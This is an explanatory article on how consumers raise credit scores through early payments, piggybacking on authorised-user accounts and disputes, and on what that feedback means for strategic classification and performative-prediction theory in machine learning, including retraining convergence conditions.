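# Gaming of credit scores and what it shows about decision-dependent distributions

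## Credit scores, gaming and data that depend on the rule

A credit score is a number, computed from a person's credit record, that ranks people by the risk that they will not repay a loan. Lenders use scores to decide whom to lend to and at what price. A good score is worth money and the main factors behind it are publicly known, so applicants have a reason to change those factors before they apply. A lender who adopts a scoring rule may therefore change the population that the rule is meant to sort, and the records the lender collects afterwards partly depend on the rule. Credit scoring has become the standard example of this feedback in two branches of machine-learning theory, strategic classification and performative prediction.

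### What goes into a score, and where the cutoffs lie

The best-known American credit score is the FICO score, which the company FICO (formerly Fair Isaac) introduced in 1989. It generally runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a safer borrower. The score is based on a person's credit report, a file on their loans and cards that each of the three large credit bureaus keeps separately. FICO (2026) gives rough weights for five groups of information. Payment history, including how recent, severe and frequent any late payments were, accounts for about 35 percent of the score. Amounts owed account for about 30 percent, and an important factor in that group is utilisation, the share of a person's credit limits in use. The age of the accounts counts for about 15 percent, the mix of account types for about 10 percent, and recent applications and new accounts for about 10 percent. The score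 does not include income, although a lender may look at it separately.

A person has more than one credit score. According to *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the score depends on the scoring model, the credit bureau that supplied the data and the day it is calculated.

Lenders turn scores into decisions using cutoffs, values at which the decision or the price changes abruptly. One lender may keep its lowest rates for people above 730, and another for people above 760. Some of the most consequential cutoffs in the American mortgage market come from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from the lenders who make them. It charges the lender a fee that depends on the borrower's score, and lenders commonly pass it on. The fees in Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) fall in steps as the score rises.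 For a long-term loan that covers 80 percent of a home's price, the fee is 1.25 percent of the loan at a FICO score of 739 and 0.875 percent at 740. On a $300,000 loan, that one-point difference lowers the fee by $1,125, and raising the score from 740 to 759 doesn't lower it further. Lenders may instead use a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, for which the fees are the same but every cutoff is 20 points higher.

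Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) also sets a minimum score of 620 for fixed-rate loans and 640 for adjustable-rate loans when a human underwriter assesses them. Loans that go through the company's automated system, Desktop Underwriter, have no minimum. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced the removal of the previous minimum, also 620, for new files from 16 November 2025. Scoring models change too, since FICO releases a new version every few years. Theorists write θ for the parameters of the scoring model or cutoff that a lender is using at a given time.

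### Gaming and improvement

Suppose an applicant, Dana, has one credit card with a limit of $5,000. She charges about $2,000 a month and always pays the bill in full. myFICO's *Myth Busting* explains that card issuers generally report balances to the bureaus once a month, on the day the statement closes, and that the bill falls due about three weeks later. Dana's file therefore shows a balance of $2,000 and a utilisation of 40 percent, although she pays no interest. Shortly before applying for a mortgage, she pays $1,800 a few days before her statement closes, so her file shows a balance of $200, or 4 percent. Most versions of the FICO score count only the latest reported balance, so her score rises, say from 725 to 745. Her income and spending haven't changed, and she is just as likely to keep up a mortgage as before.

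Luis, also invented, starts at 725 for a different reason. He forgets bills, and his file shows several payments more than 30 days late. He sets up automatic payments and keeps enough in the account to cover them. As the late payments get older and he makes no new ones, he too eventually reaches 745.

Dana's 20 points came from gaming, because she changed a measured feature without changing how likely she was to repay. Luis's count as improvement, since the change he made also makes him more likely to repay. Calling Dana's change gaming does not imply dishonesty. She told no lies, and myFICO, the consumer site of the company that makes the score, recommends paying early as she did.

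The lender gives two applicants at 745 the same price, and the difference between them appears only later, in repayment. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have low reported utilisation and 2 percent of them will default, while another 1,000 have high reported utilisation and 6 percent will default. Half of the high group then learn about closing dates and do what Dana did, with no change in their finances. The low group grows to 1,500 people with 50 expected defaults, a rate of 3.3 percent. Low utilisation has become a weaker sign of safety, even though nobody has become a worse borrower. If those 500 people had lowered their default risk to 2 percent along with their balances, the low group's default rate would have stayed at 2 percent.

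The two kinds of act are hard to tell apart by looking at the act alone. Someone who uses a raise to pay down a card has probably become a safer borrower, while someone who empties an emergency fund to do it may have become a riskier one. The credit file looks the same in both cases. FICO reports that people who use a high share of their credit limits are more likely to have trouble with payments, but this correlation across people doesn't show how a given person's risk changes when their balance falls.

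### Goodhart and Lucas

Economists had described the general problem long before it was framed in terms of machine learning. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote in an article on monetary policy that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it to control something. A teaching note from Lancaster University gives the example of a government that restricts the sale of wedding rings to try to slow population growth. Ring sales, marriages and births may be correlated, but couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

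Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a later wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997. It is more sweeping than Goodhart's original, which described a tendency. Neither version includes an estimate of how much or how quickly a measure degrades. In the arithmetic above, low utilisation remained informative after half of the high-utilisation applicants gamed the rule, with default rates of 3.3 percent for low utilisation and 6 percent for high.

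Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave a reason why such regularities break down. Forecasters estimated how households and firms respond to income, prices and taxes, and then simulated the economy under untried policies. These simulations are valid only if the estimated relations stay the same when the policy changes. "Everything we know about dynamic economic theory indicates that this presumption is unjustified," Lucas wrote. The relations summarize decisions that people base on what they expect to happen. His simplest example was household spending. If people spend according to their lasting income, the observed link between spending and this month's income depends on how much of the month-to-month variation is lasting. A policy that makes income changes more temporary will weaken the link, even if every household reasons as it did before.

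Lucas granted that the models forecast well over short periods. His objection would hold even against a modeller who knew the true relations before a policy change exactly, because the relations are different afterwards. Similarly, a lender who knows exactly how applicants behave when the best price starts at a score of 740 can use that knowledge to forecast next month's applicants under the same cutoff, but cannot infer from this alone how people would behave if the cutoff were 760.

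### A game in which the lender moves first

Computer scientists turned this into a formal problem in the 2010s. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer (2011) modelled prediction as a game between someone who builds a predictor and an adversary who generates the data, such as a spammer facing a filter. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters (2016) developed a version called *strategic classification*, which fits lending well. The lender first commits to a rule. Applicants see the rule, and each weighs the value of approval against the effort and expense of changing the features it measures. The lender then applies the rule to the changed features. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. A lender who anticipates these changes will take them into account when choosing the rule, for instance by setting a higher cutoff than the original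 data would suggest. The 2016 model assumes that changing the features never changes an applicant's true quality, so it treats every change as gaming and leaves out applicants who become more likely to repay.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes how a population responds to a rule without specifying individual applicants' costs and benefits. Its distribution map D(θ) gives, for each rule θ, the distribution of features and outcomes in the population once that rule is in use. Strategic classification is a special case in which the applicants' calculations generate the map. The drawback of this generality is that the lender generally does not know D and can observe it only at rules that someone has used. D also depends only on the rule, so the same rule always produces the same distribution, whenever the lender adopts it and whatever came before. This is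 a considerable idealisation for credit, because a recession changes who defaults under an unchanged rule, and know-how about closing dates spreads over years.

With D in hand, one can say what it means for a rule to do well. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly rule θ predicts for a person Z with given features and outcome. The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss over the population that θ itself brings about:

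PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

The rule affects the performative risk (PR) both by making the predictions and by influencing the data. In ordinary machine learning, the data distribution is fixed, so the rule only makes predictions. A rule that minimises PR is *performatively optimal*.

In practice, lenders use a simpler method called retraining. They collect data under the current rule, fit a new model to it, put that model into use, and later repeat the process. Each round replaces θₜ with θₜ₊₁, the rule with the smallest average loss on D(θₜ). A *stable point* is a rule at which retraining stops because the rule is already the best fit to the data it produces. *Performative Prediction*, a later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) with the same main title, compares stable points to echo chambers. At a stable point, the lender's data give no reason to change the rule,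 even though a better one may exist.

### The biased coin

A small example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that stable and optimal rules can differ. They describe a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, but the example also works for lending. Let X be +1 for a borrower with a clean record and −1 for one with a blemished record. The lender predicts that the borrower will repay with probability ½ + θX, where θ is the weight given to the record. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the correct weight if predictions had no effect and ε is the strength of the feedback. The feedback arises because a favourable prediction brings a cheaper loan, which is easier to repay, while an unfavourable one brings a more expensive loan, which is harder to repay. The loss is the squared difference between the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and the prediction.

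Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. A lender who fits the model to data from before any rule was in use chooses θ = μ = 0.2 and predicts that 70 percent of clean-record borrowers will repay. Once that rule is in force, 74 percent do. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, and further rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, converging to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the lender correctly predicts that 75 percent will repay. The performative risk, however, is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3.

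| Rule | θ | Predicted repayment, clean record | Actual repayment, clean record | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the original data | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable point | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal rule has the smallest loss even though it is overconfident, because bolder predictions push the probability of repayment further from 50%, and outcomes that are closer to certain are easier to predict. A lender who started at the optimum and retrained would find that a weight of 0.267 fits the data best and adopt it. Further retraining would move the weight towards 0.25.

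Nobody in this example games the score. Only repayment responds to the rule, and the records stay the same, whereas Dana's record changed without any change in repayment. D(θ) covers both cases because it is a joint distribution over features and outcomes. For this reason, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* against treating the subject as Goodhart's law under a new name. When a navigation service recommends a quick route and drivers crowd onto it, the prediction becomes wrong even though nobody tried to manipulate it.

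### Smooth under one rule, or smooth from rule to rule

Retraining converged in the coin example because each change in θ moved the true weight by only a fifth as much. The general guarantees require a similar bound on how far D(θ) moves per unit of change in the rule. Perdomo and colleagues call this bound sensitivity and also denote it by ε.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. The argument that it can requires a response without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it for a forecast between 0 and 1. If the curve of outcome against forecast is continuous and stays inside the unit square, it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. A curve with a jump may not meet it. For example, if the outcome is 0.8 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0.2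 otherwise, no forecast comes true.

Whether real applicants respond without jumps is an empirical question with two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the distribution of scores is smooth under one rule, with no pile-up of people just above a cutoff and no gap just below it. The second is whether the distribution changes smoothly when the rule changes, so that a slightly different rule produces only a slightly different population.

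Whether scores are smoothly distributed under one rule does not determine how much the distribution changes when the rule changes. Suppose a lender's cutoff is 740 and everyone who falls up to ten points short manages to reach it exactly. The distribution then has a spike at 740 and a gap just below. If the lender moves the cutoff to 741, the spike and the gap shift by a point and the population as a whole barely changes. Now suppose applicants ignore closing dates while utilisation makes up less than a quarter of the score, but all start paying early once it makes up more. A lender who raises the weight from just under a quarter to just over it will face very different credit files, although a histogram of scores could be smooth under either weight.

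## Recorded methods of raising a score, and how scorers have answered them

Dana's early payment costs nothing and changes one number in her credit file. Other methods cost thousands of dollars or require lying, and some change a file far more. The best documented is *piggybacking*, in which a person becomes an authorised user of someone else's credit card so that the card's history counts towards their own score.

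### Why someone else's card counts

An authorised user can make purchases with a credit card but has no legal duty to pay the bill. The account usually appears in the user's credit file as well as the cardholder's. *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?*, a guide from the credit bureau Experian, says the file will include the card's limit and payment history. But the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City notes that some lenders don't report authorised users and some scoring models don't count them.

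*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) traces the practice to Regulation B, an anti-discrimination rule that the Federal Reserve Board issued in 1975 to carry out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Women had complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts in the husband's name alone. When an authorised user is married to the cardholder, Regulation B therefore requires lenders to report the account's history for both spouses and to consider that history, when it is available, if the user applies for credit. The Board also reasoned that the user had often done as much as the cardholder to keep the account in good order.

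Lenders generally reported all authorised users without marking which were spouses. Model builders could not tell spouses from other relatives or strangers, so the FICO score traditionally gave accounts on which a person was an authorised user the same weight as the person's own.

Whichever card a family chooses, the account's whole history enters the user's file, even if the user joined last month. Ralph Roberts, a Michigan property broker, described trying this in Marketplace's radio report *My credit stinks. Can I borrow yours?* (2007). He added his teenage daughter to one of his cards, and a couple of months later she had 19 years of credit history, although she was not yet 19. The method can raise the age of a person's accounts, improve their payment record and lower their utilisation at once.

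### The trade in strangers' accounts

Roberts's daughter paid nothing for the change, but around 2007 companies began to sell places on accounts to people without a helpful relative. Avery and colleagues cite industry sources who said that a buyer paid between $1,000 and $2,000, while the cardholder who rented out the place could earn about $200 a month. The buyer did not receive the card or its number, and so could not spend on the account. The cardholder still took a risk, because a buyer who got a card directly from the bank could legally run up charges.

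These prices are comparable to the gains. On the $300,000 mortgage discussed earlier, crossing the 740 cutoff lowers Fannie Mae's fee by $1,125. That saving alone might cover the cost of a cheap place for a buyer just below the cutoff, but a buyer far from any cutoff might get nothing for the money.

Avery and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had taken no action against the sellers. In March 2020, the agency announced a settlement with BoostMyScore, a Denver company, and its chief executive, William Airy. The company charged from $325 to $4,000 or more. It advertised that many customers gained about 120 points in as little as two weeks, and it coached cardholders on how to end a phone call if bank staff grew curious. The FTC alleged that the company couldn't support its claims about score gains and had charged illegal advance fees. The settlement barred the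 company from selling places on accounts to people who would have no real access to those accounts. It also included a $6.6 million judgment, most of which the FTC agreed to suspend because the defendants could not pay.

The advertised 120 points are therefore poor evidence of what buyers obtained. They do establish what buyers were hoping for.

### What a borrowed account is worth

Avery and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation. Their nationally representative sample of credit records from June 2003 included 232,467 with enough information to score. Commercial scoring formulas are secret, so they used a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate industry practice. It ranks people from 0 to 100, and one point equals roughly five FICO points. They added one excellent card to every record and scored everyone again with the same model. The card was opened in March 1987 and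 had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

The average gain was 6.9 points, or about 35 on the FICO scale, but it depended heavily on what was already in the file. The last column below covers people who started in subprime, the lowest of the bands lenders commonly use (the others are near-prime, prime and super-prime).

| Records | Average gain, 0–100 scale | Approximate FICO points | Subprime borrowers who rose to a higher band |
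|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 | 35 | 28% |
| Oldest own account under two years | 22.4 | 112 | 43% |
| Two or fewer own accounts | 19.4 | 97 | 50% |
| More than ten own accounts | 3.5 | 17 | 19% |
| Two or more late payments in past two years | 5.8 | 29 | 8% |

The sellers aimed at people with damaged credit, but people with several recent late payments gained much less than people with short files. An old card with a clean record raises a score a lot when the file contains little else, but it does not remove late payments already on the file.

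About 1 percent of people lost points when they received the excellent card. The model has three separate formulas: one for files with at most two accounts, one for longer files with serious problems, and one for longer files without them. An extra account could move a person from the first formula to the second, where an old problem counted against them more. Features also enter each formula in steps, so a small change in an account's age may add nothing to the score, while another change of the same size adds several points. Piggybacking changes an applicant's file abruptly, but the scoring model can make the score jump even when the file changes gradually.

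Avery and colleagues meant the simulated card as a reasonable upper bound, and the authorised-user accounts that people already had raised scores far less. About 35 percent of the sample had at least one. When the researchers removed these accounts from the files and left the model unchanged, they found that the accounts had added half a point on average (two or three FICO points), with a median of zero. For people with at most two accounts of their own, the average was 4.8 points.

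Becoming an authorised user can also lower a score. LendingTree, a loan marketplace, examined about 5,000 people with scores of 620 to 659 who became authorised users in the winter of 2024–25. Those whose utilisation then rose lost 34 points on average between the month before they joined and three months afterwards. The analysis had no comparison group, so the loss may partly reflect what these people did with their own cards.

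### Whether the borrowed history predicts repayment

Gaming weakens a score only if the borrowed history predicts repayment less well than its weight in the score implies. An authorised user doesn't owe the debt, so the account's record may reflect only the cardholder's habits. But the user may be the one who pays the household's bills, or may be able to count on the cardholder for help.

Avery and colleagues tested this by building the model a second time without authorised-user accounts. They checked both versions against people's repayment on new accounts of their own, opened in the second half of 2003 and followed to the end of 2004. Their main measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which shows how well a score separates borrowers who repay from those who fall seriously behind, with 100 for perfect separation. Including authorised-user accounts made the score slightly more predictive,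 and helped most when people had little other credit history. It raised the statistic from 57.0 to 57.1 overall, and from 40.2 to 42.7 for people with at most two accounts of their own.

This result predates the rapid growth of the trade in strangers' accounts. In 2003 an authorised user was usually a relative, and such users were also safer than average on their own records. Their mean VantageScore, which then ignored authorised-user accounts, was 784, against 729 for everyone else. Goodhart's and Lucas's warnings apply here, because a correlation that holds while families share cards for their own reasons may not hold once people buy places on strangers' accounts to raise their scores.

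More recent work suggests that scores overrate borrowed history even within families. Money (2026) reported on a study in which a team from Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison analysed credit records spanning 16 years. Young adults who had been authorised users on relatives' cards began with scores about 30 points higher than others their age, with gains ranging from 22 to 42 points depending on how long they had been on the card. These authorised users were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers estimated the interest saved on a $350,000 thirty-year mortgage at roughly $13,265.

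These borrowers then repaid less well than their scores implied. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind than people who started at the same score without help. For those with long borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. After a few years their scores tended to drop. Family wealth is an unlikely explanation, since well-off parents would presumably make default rarer. Some of the difference may arise because the young users obtained more loans, and each loan is another chance to fall behind.

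The two studies are compatible, because authorised users can be safer than the average person and still riskier than their scores imply. In that case, a model predicts risk better with authorised-user accounts than without them, and better still if it gives them less weight than a person's own accounts.

It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. In *Born to Be (Sub)Prime*, Bach, Campa and colleagues (2023) found that inheriting a parent's credit history raises a young person's first score and that first scores are very persistent. They suggest a self-fulfilling process where a low score keeps people from borrowing and so from building a better record. This resembles the feedback in the biased-coin example. The fading that the Rice and Wisconsin researchers describe may therefore be only partial.

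### Fair Isaac's answer

Fair Isaac, as FICO was then called, first planned to ignore authorised-user histories altogether. In June 2007 Tom Quinn, one of its executives, told Marketplace that the next generation of FICO scores would do so from that September. The company's early research indicated that about 75 percent of people with a credit history would see no change. Many of the others were spouses and children who had not paid to be added to a stranger's account.

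The company then backed down from removing authorised-user accounts completely. FICO 8, which reached lenders in 2009, still counts them, but Avery and colleagues report that it gives them less weight than before. Complete removal would have been hard to reconcile with Regulation B, which requires lenders to consider a spouse's shared account when its history is available. Some competitors had excluded the accounts from the start. Equifax said in an announcement carried by insideARM, a trade news site, that buying a place on a card had never affected VantageScore or its own Risk Score 3.0.

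The Federal Reserve data give an idea of how removing authorised-user accounts completely would have affected scores. When Avery and colleagues refitted the model without these accounts, authorised users lost only 0.3 points on average, but those with at most two accounts of their own lost 5.2, or about 26 FICO points. A defence against strangers would therefore have most hurt the people who had gained most from a relative's card. Avery and colleagues did not test Fair Isaac's compromise, and FICO has not published how it works. Estimating the response to the new model would require a before-and-after comparison of the population that faced it, and no such comparison is public.

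The trade outlived FICO 8, as the BoostMyScore case shows. One likely reason is that lenders choose when to adopt a new model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept requiring older FICO versions for many years, so the reduced weight did not reach much of the mortgage market. An applicant in 2010 might face the old rule at a mortgage lender and the new one at a card company. The distribution map D(θ) allows for only one rule at a time, which simplifies the credit market considerably.

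### Disputes that erase true debts

A false dispute raises a score by removing bad history from a file, whereas piggybacking adds good history. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bureau must investigate an entry that a consumer disputes, usually within 30 days, and delete it if nobody can verify it. Victims of identity theft have a faster remedy, since the bureau must block the entry within four business days of receiving proof of identity, an identity-theft report and a statement that the debt is not theirs.

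Someone who falsely reports a theft can use this remedy to hide a debt they owe. This is free, but lying in an official report can be a crime, and the bureau may restore the entry if it discovers the lie. A slower method is to send many disputes at once, hoping that a lender will fail to answer one in time. Credit-repair companies sell disputes by subscription, and an advertisement next to Money's article offered unlimited disputes to all three bureaus for $79 or $119 a month. These disputes are not necessarily false, since many people have real errors to correct.

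Both methods act on payment history, the category with the largest weight in the FICO score. Each success removes a whole entry from the file, so the change is a jump, and a person with four bad entries may make four such jumps. The main defence is to check claims, because a scoring model cannot give less weight to an entry it no longer receives.

Studies of other deletions give a rough idea of the effect on accuracy. *Why Addition Is Better Than Subtraction* (Turner, Walker and Moore, 2021) used 10 million credit records to simulate a policy of removing negative entries from everyone's record. Average scores rose but became less accurate, and lenders responded by requiring higher scores. *Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) considered a narrower policy of temporarily hiding every missed payment that occurs during a natural disaster. Depending on its terms,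 the policy would hide between 2 and 33 percent of all missed payments but reduce predictive performance by only 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Borrowers with no missed payments to hide would pay higher interest rates as a result.

The small loss makes sense when the rest of a file contains much of the same information. False disputes could do more damage per deleted entry, because people who lie in a dispute will choose the entries that lower their scores most, while a disaster hides missed payments regardless of what they reveal about the borrower.

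### Scores that use a longer history

American mortgage lending is moving towards credit scores that are harder to raise with Dana's method. In 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both use about two years of monthly account data rather than relying mainly on the latest balance.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model used Dana's average utilisation over 24 months. One early payment takes her from 40 to 4 percent under the older kind of score, but it would lower this average only to 38.5 percent. Each further month of paying early would take off another 1.5 points. Paying early would still require only attention, but she would have to start two years before applying to get the full effect. The real formulas are secret and also use the direction in which balances are moving, so each month's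 early payment need not have the same effect.

A longer history would be more useful if it included what people pay as well as what they owe. Someone who clears a $2,000 bill every month can have the same reported balance as someone who carries a $2,000 debt. Guttman-Kenney and Andrés Shahidinejad found that the sharing of actual credit card payment amounts with the US bureaus fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022. Lenders had withheld this information because competitors could use it to find the lenders' most profitable customers. The newer scores are therefore calculated from less information than their design allows.

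A longer window of balance history also does little to stop piggybacking. If the model counts authorised-user accounts, a person added to a well-kept card gets two years of low balances on their own file.

### How many people do it

Researchers who work on strategic classification often cite this kind of evidence. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), for example, cites a consumer guide to piggybacking. Guides, advertisements and lawsuits show that a method exists and that some people pay for it, but not how many. Avery and colleagues did not try to count cases of piggybacking. They judged that identifying it in bureau data is "difficult if not impossible", because a place on an account bought from a stranger looks the same as one given by a relative.

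Counts of shared accounts don't show how many people share them to raise a score. According to Orrick's *CFPB research finds individual credit data may understate household-level debt burdens* (2026), a law firm's summary, about 38 percent of people with a credit record shared an account in June 2024 with someone who lived in the same census tract and was within ten years of their age. That share has been stable since 2009. This definition mainly captures couples and misses most parents and children, as well as most strangers who met through a broker. The Rice and Wisconsin researchers found that about 16 percent of 21-year-olds were authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010. But parents also add children to cards for convenience or to teach them to manage money, and some may not know that this affects a score.

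Lawsuits also overrepresent methods that involve a seller or a lie. Nobody sues a person for paying down a card before buying a home, although far more people may do that than rent a stranger's account.

The size of individual jumps in score is little guide to the change in the population without a count of how many people made them. If 1 percent of applicants gain 100 points each, the average rises by one point, the same as if every applicant gained one. The population can also respond smoothly even when individual scores jump. Suppose a scoring company slightly raises the weight on authorised-user accounts. If people differ in how much they value a higher score, a few more will buy a place on a card, and the distribution will shift a little. If most of them are waiting for the same threshold, or all learn of the method from the same website in the same month, a small change in the rule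 could coincide with a large change in the applicants. The recorded cases are consistent with either pattern.

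## What retraining theory requires of the population's response

A sudden change in applicants' behaviour can disrupt a lender's repeated retraining, depending on how far the population moves when the rule changes. Measuring that movement requires a distance between populations, and the two most common distances can give very different results.

### Two distances

Suppose every applicant has a reported utilisation of 0.60 under one rule and 0.61 under another. Wasserstein distance is the least average distance probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Everyone moves by 0.01, so the distance is 0.01. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. The event "utilisation is exactly 0.60" has probability 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, so the total variation distance is 1, the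 highest possible value. If everyone moved to 0.90 instead, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 0.30, but the total variation distance would still be 1.

Two responses with the same Wasserstein distance can also differ in total variation distance. The earlier example compared 1 percent of applicants gaining 100 points each with every applicant gaining one point. The Wasserstein distance is one point in both cases, but the total variation distance is at most 0.01 in the first and can be far larger in the second.

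In lending, the choice between Wasserstein distance and total variation matters most when many people make small moves. For example, if a cutoff rises by one point and the applicants clustered at it raise their scores to match, the distribution changes little in Wasserstein distance but can change a lot in total variation.

### Sensitivity

Perdomo and colleagues use Wasserstein distance, written W₁. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for every pair of rules θ and θ′,

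W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. If ε is zero, the data do not depend on the rule at all. In the biased-coin example, raising the weight θ by 0.1 turns 2 percent of clean-record borrowers from defaulters into repayers and does the reverse to 2 percent of blemished-record borrowers. The population moves by 0.02, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

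This is a stronger requirement than continuity, because ε limits how steep the response can be. A continuous response has no jumps but can be arbitrarily steep.

The condition is hard to check because it must hold for every pair of rules. A lender with data from two rules can divide the distance between the two populations by the distance between the rules. If nothing else changed between the two periods, the result is a lower bound on ε. Data from a handful of rules cannot give an upper bound, because applicants might react more sharply to a rule that nobody has tried.

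### Two properties of the loss

The size of ε means little on its own because it depends on the units of the features and parameters. The theory combines ε with two properties of the loss ℓ, both of which concern its gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, and how steep that rise is.

*Joint smoothness* (β) means that the loss gradient changes by at most β when a person's data or the rule's parameters move by one unit. An applicant who alters a feature slightly can then change the fitted model only slightly.

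*Strong convexity* (γ) means that the loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, like a bowl. The larger γ is, the less the best rule can move when the data change by a given amount. When the loss is the squared difference between an outcome and a single predicted number, β and γ are equal.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues applies when the loss is β-jointly smooth and γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting rule. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

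The proof compares what retraining does to two rules. This sketch follows the compact version by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. Let θ and φ be two rules a distance d apart, and let G(θ) be the rule that best fits D(θ), so that one round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ).

1. By sensitivity, the populations D(θ) and D(φ) are at most εd apart.
2. By smoothness, the average gradient at any given rule differs between the two populations by at most βεd.
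3. At G(φ), the average gradient over D(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit to that population. Over D(θ), the average gradient at G(φ) is therefore at most βεd.
4. By strong convexity, the average gradient over D(θ) is at least γr at any rule a distance r from the best fit G(θ). Let r be the distance from G(θ) to G(φ). Then γr ≤ βεd.

Dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two rules closer together. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point. Retraining leaves that point where it is, so every other rule must approach it. (Step 3 assumes that the best rule is not at the edge of the permitted range, but the full proof covers that case too.)

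In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so each round should leave the weight a fifth as far from the stable point as before. The weights computed earlier fit this prediction, with distances of 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0004.

### What happens as the response gets stronger

In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 + εθ when the prediction is θ, and the loss function is squared error. For instance, θ could be the percentage of its lending that a lender expects to lose. The lender charges more when it expects to lose more, which causes further defaults. It loses 1 percent if it expects to lose nothing, and ε percentage points more for each point it expects to lose. Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the percentage the lender most recently lost.

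| ε | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Where retraining ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.439 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Rises without limit |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.368 | Rises without limit |

Here γ/β is 1, and retraining fails once ε reaches 1. At ε = 1, no stable point exists. At ε = 1.2, there is a stable point at −5, but retraining moves away from it, and a loss rate cannot be negative. If the lender caps its predictions at 5 percent, retraining climbs to 5 and stays there. Actual losses are then 7 percent, but the rule is stable because 5 is the best prediction allowed.

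Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. With ε = 0.5, the prediction is within 0.1 of the stable point after 5 rounds, but with ε = 0.9 it takes 44 rounds. A lender who adopted a new model every two years would then need 88 years, and D(θ) is very unlikely to stay the same for that long.

The theorem also assumes that the lender sees the whole population in every round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to a small neighbourhood of the stable point only when ε is below half of γ/β. The number of applicants they require grows exponentially with the number of features.

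### Jumps, steep slopes and flat losses

In the best-known counterexample in the original paper, the population's response jumps. A lender assigns everyone the same probability of default, θ. If θ is at least one half, nobody defaults, perhaps because a worried lender watches its borrowers closely. If θ is below one half, everybody defaults. A lender who starts at 0 sees everyone default and moves to 1, then sees no defaults and moves back to 0, repeating the cycle forever, so there is no stable point. There is also no finite ε that bounds the response. Predictions of 0.499 and 0.5 are 0.001 apart but produce populations that are 1 apart, so ε would have to be at least 1,000, and closer pairs of predictions would require a larger ε still.

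Replacing the jump with a continuous slope does not solve the problem. Suppose the default rate falls linearly from 1 at a prediction of 0.4 to 0 at a prediction of 0.6. There is now a stable point at 0.5, as the argument of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon requires. But the sensitivity is 5, so a lender who starts by predicting 0.49 moves to 0.55, then 0.25, then 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1 as before.

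Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists for any finite ε, provided that the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters have a bounded range. Retraining is guaranteed to find the stable point only if the response is also weak enough for ε to be below γ/β. Evidence that applicants respond without jumps would therefore support the existence of a stable point but would not show whether retraining finds it.

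If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge even when the population responds only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear in θ, so the best rule is always at one end of the permitted range. A slight response changes which end is best, so retraining alternates between the two ends however small ε is.

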